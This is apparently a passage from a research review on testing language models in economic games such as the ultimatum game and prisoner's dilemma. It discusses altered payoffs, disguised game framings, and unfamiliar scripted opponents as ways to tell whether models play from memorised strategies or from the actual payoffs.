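One version of the ultimatum game combines altered payoffs with a scripted partner. The script offers the model between 10 and 50 points out of 100, and rejecting an offer gives the model 40 points instead of nothing. A model should therefore reject any offer below 40. Studies usually find that people reject offers below about a third of the total, so the two rules differ on offers of 33 and 37. R1-Distill, the only reasoning-trained model, rejected offers up to 37 in over 95% of games and accepted those of 40 or more. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 but accepted 33 and 37, which matches the human threshold rather than the payoffs.

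Evaluators could do the same with tit for tat. If a lone defector earned 7 points instead of 5, alternating between defection and cooperation would average 3.5 points a round, compared with 3 for steady cooperation. A model that followed the textbook advice would keep cooperating, while one that used the payoffs to maximise its score would alternate.

### Unfamiliar scripts and remarks about programs

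Some researchers try to prevent recognition by disguising the game. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) calls the moves blue and yellow and never names the game in its 100-round matches. This removes the obvious cues, but a model can still recognise the payoffs. In Ong's version, which calls the moves X and Y, GPT-4o still described one of them as cooperation.

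Even when a game is disguised, its opponent can still be familiar to the model. *Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (2025) uses two less familiar rock-paper-scissors bots, whose probabilities for the next throw depend on whether they won or lost the last one. Another approach is to make the model work out what its opponent is like. In one condition of *Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (2026), the model gets no description of its opponent but can look up the opponent's past choices against other players.

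In the prisoner's dilemma, a slight change to tit for tat would be enough to test for recognition. Singh and colleagues' roster includes a script that copies the opponent's move from two rounds earlier. If the tested model defects only in round 3, tit for tat retaliates in round 4 and the delayed copier in round 5. Steady cooperation is the best long-run reply to both, so a model that did well only against tit for tat would probably be relying on familiarity. None of these studies compares a classic script with an unfamiliar one that has the same best response.

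Payne and Alloui-Cros didn't count how often a model remarks that its opponent is a program, or test whether noticing this changes its play. They counted remarks such as "They seem deterministic" together with all other guesses about the opponent. They suggest that Gemini cooperated in 92.5% of moves in the last tournament because it realised that its opponents weren't "simple automatons". However, that tournament kept only two of the ten scripts and added Claude 3 Haiku, so Gemini may simply have met more cooperative partners.

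In the 500-round matches of Wang and colleagues, people who knew they faced a fixed program eventually cooperated more with an extortioner, so evaluators have reason to test directly whether language models recognise a scripted opponent. They could pit a model against the same script twice, once describing the opponent as a program and once leaving its nature open, and compare the model's moves. This would work even with closed models, whose internal layers outsiders can't read.
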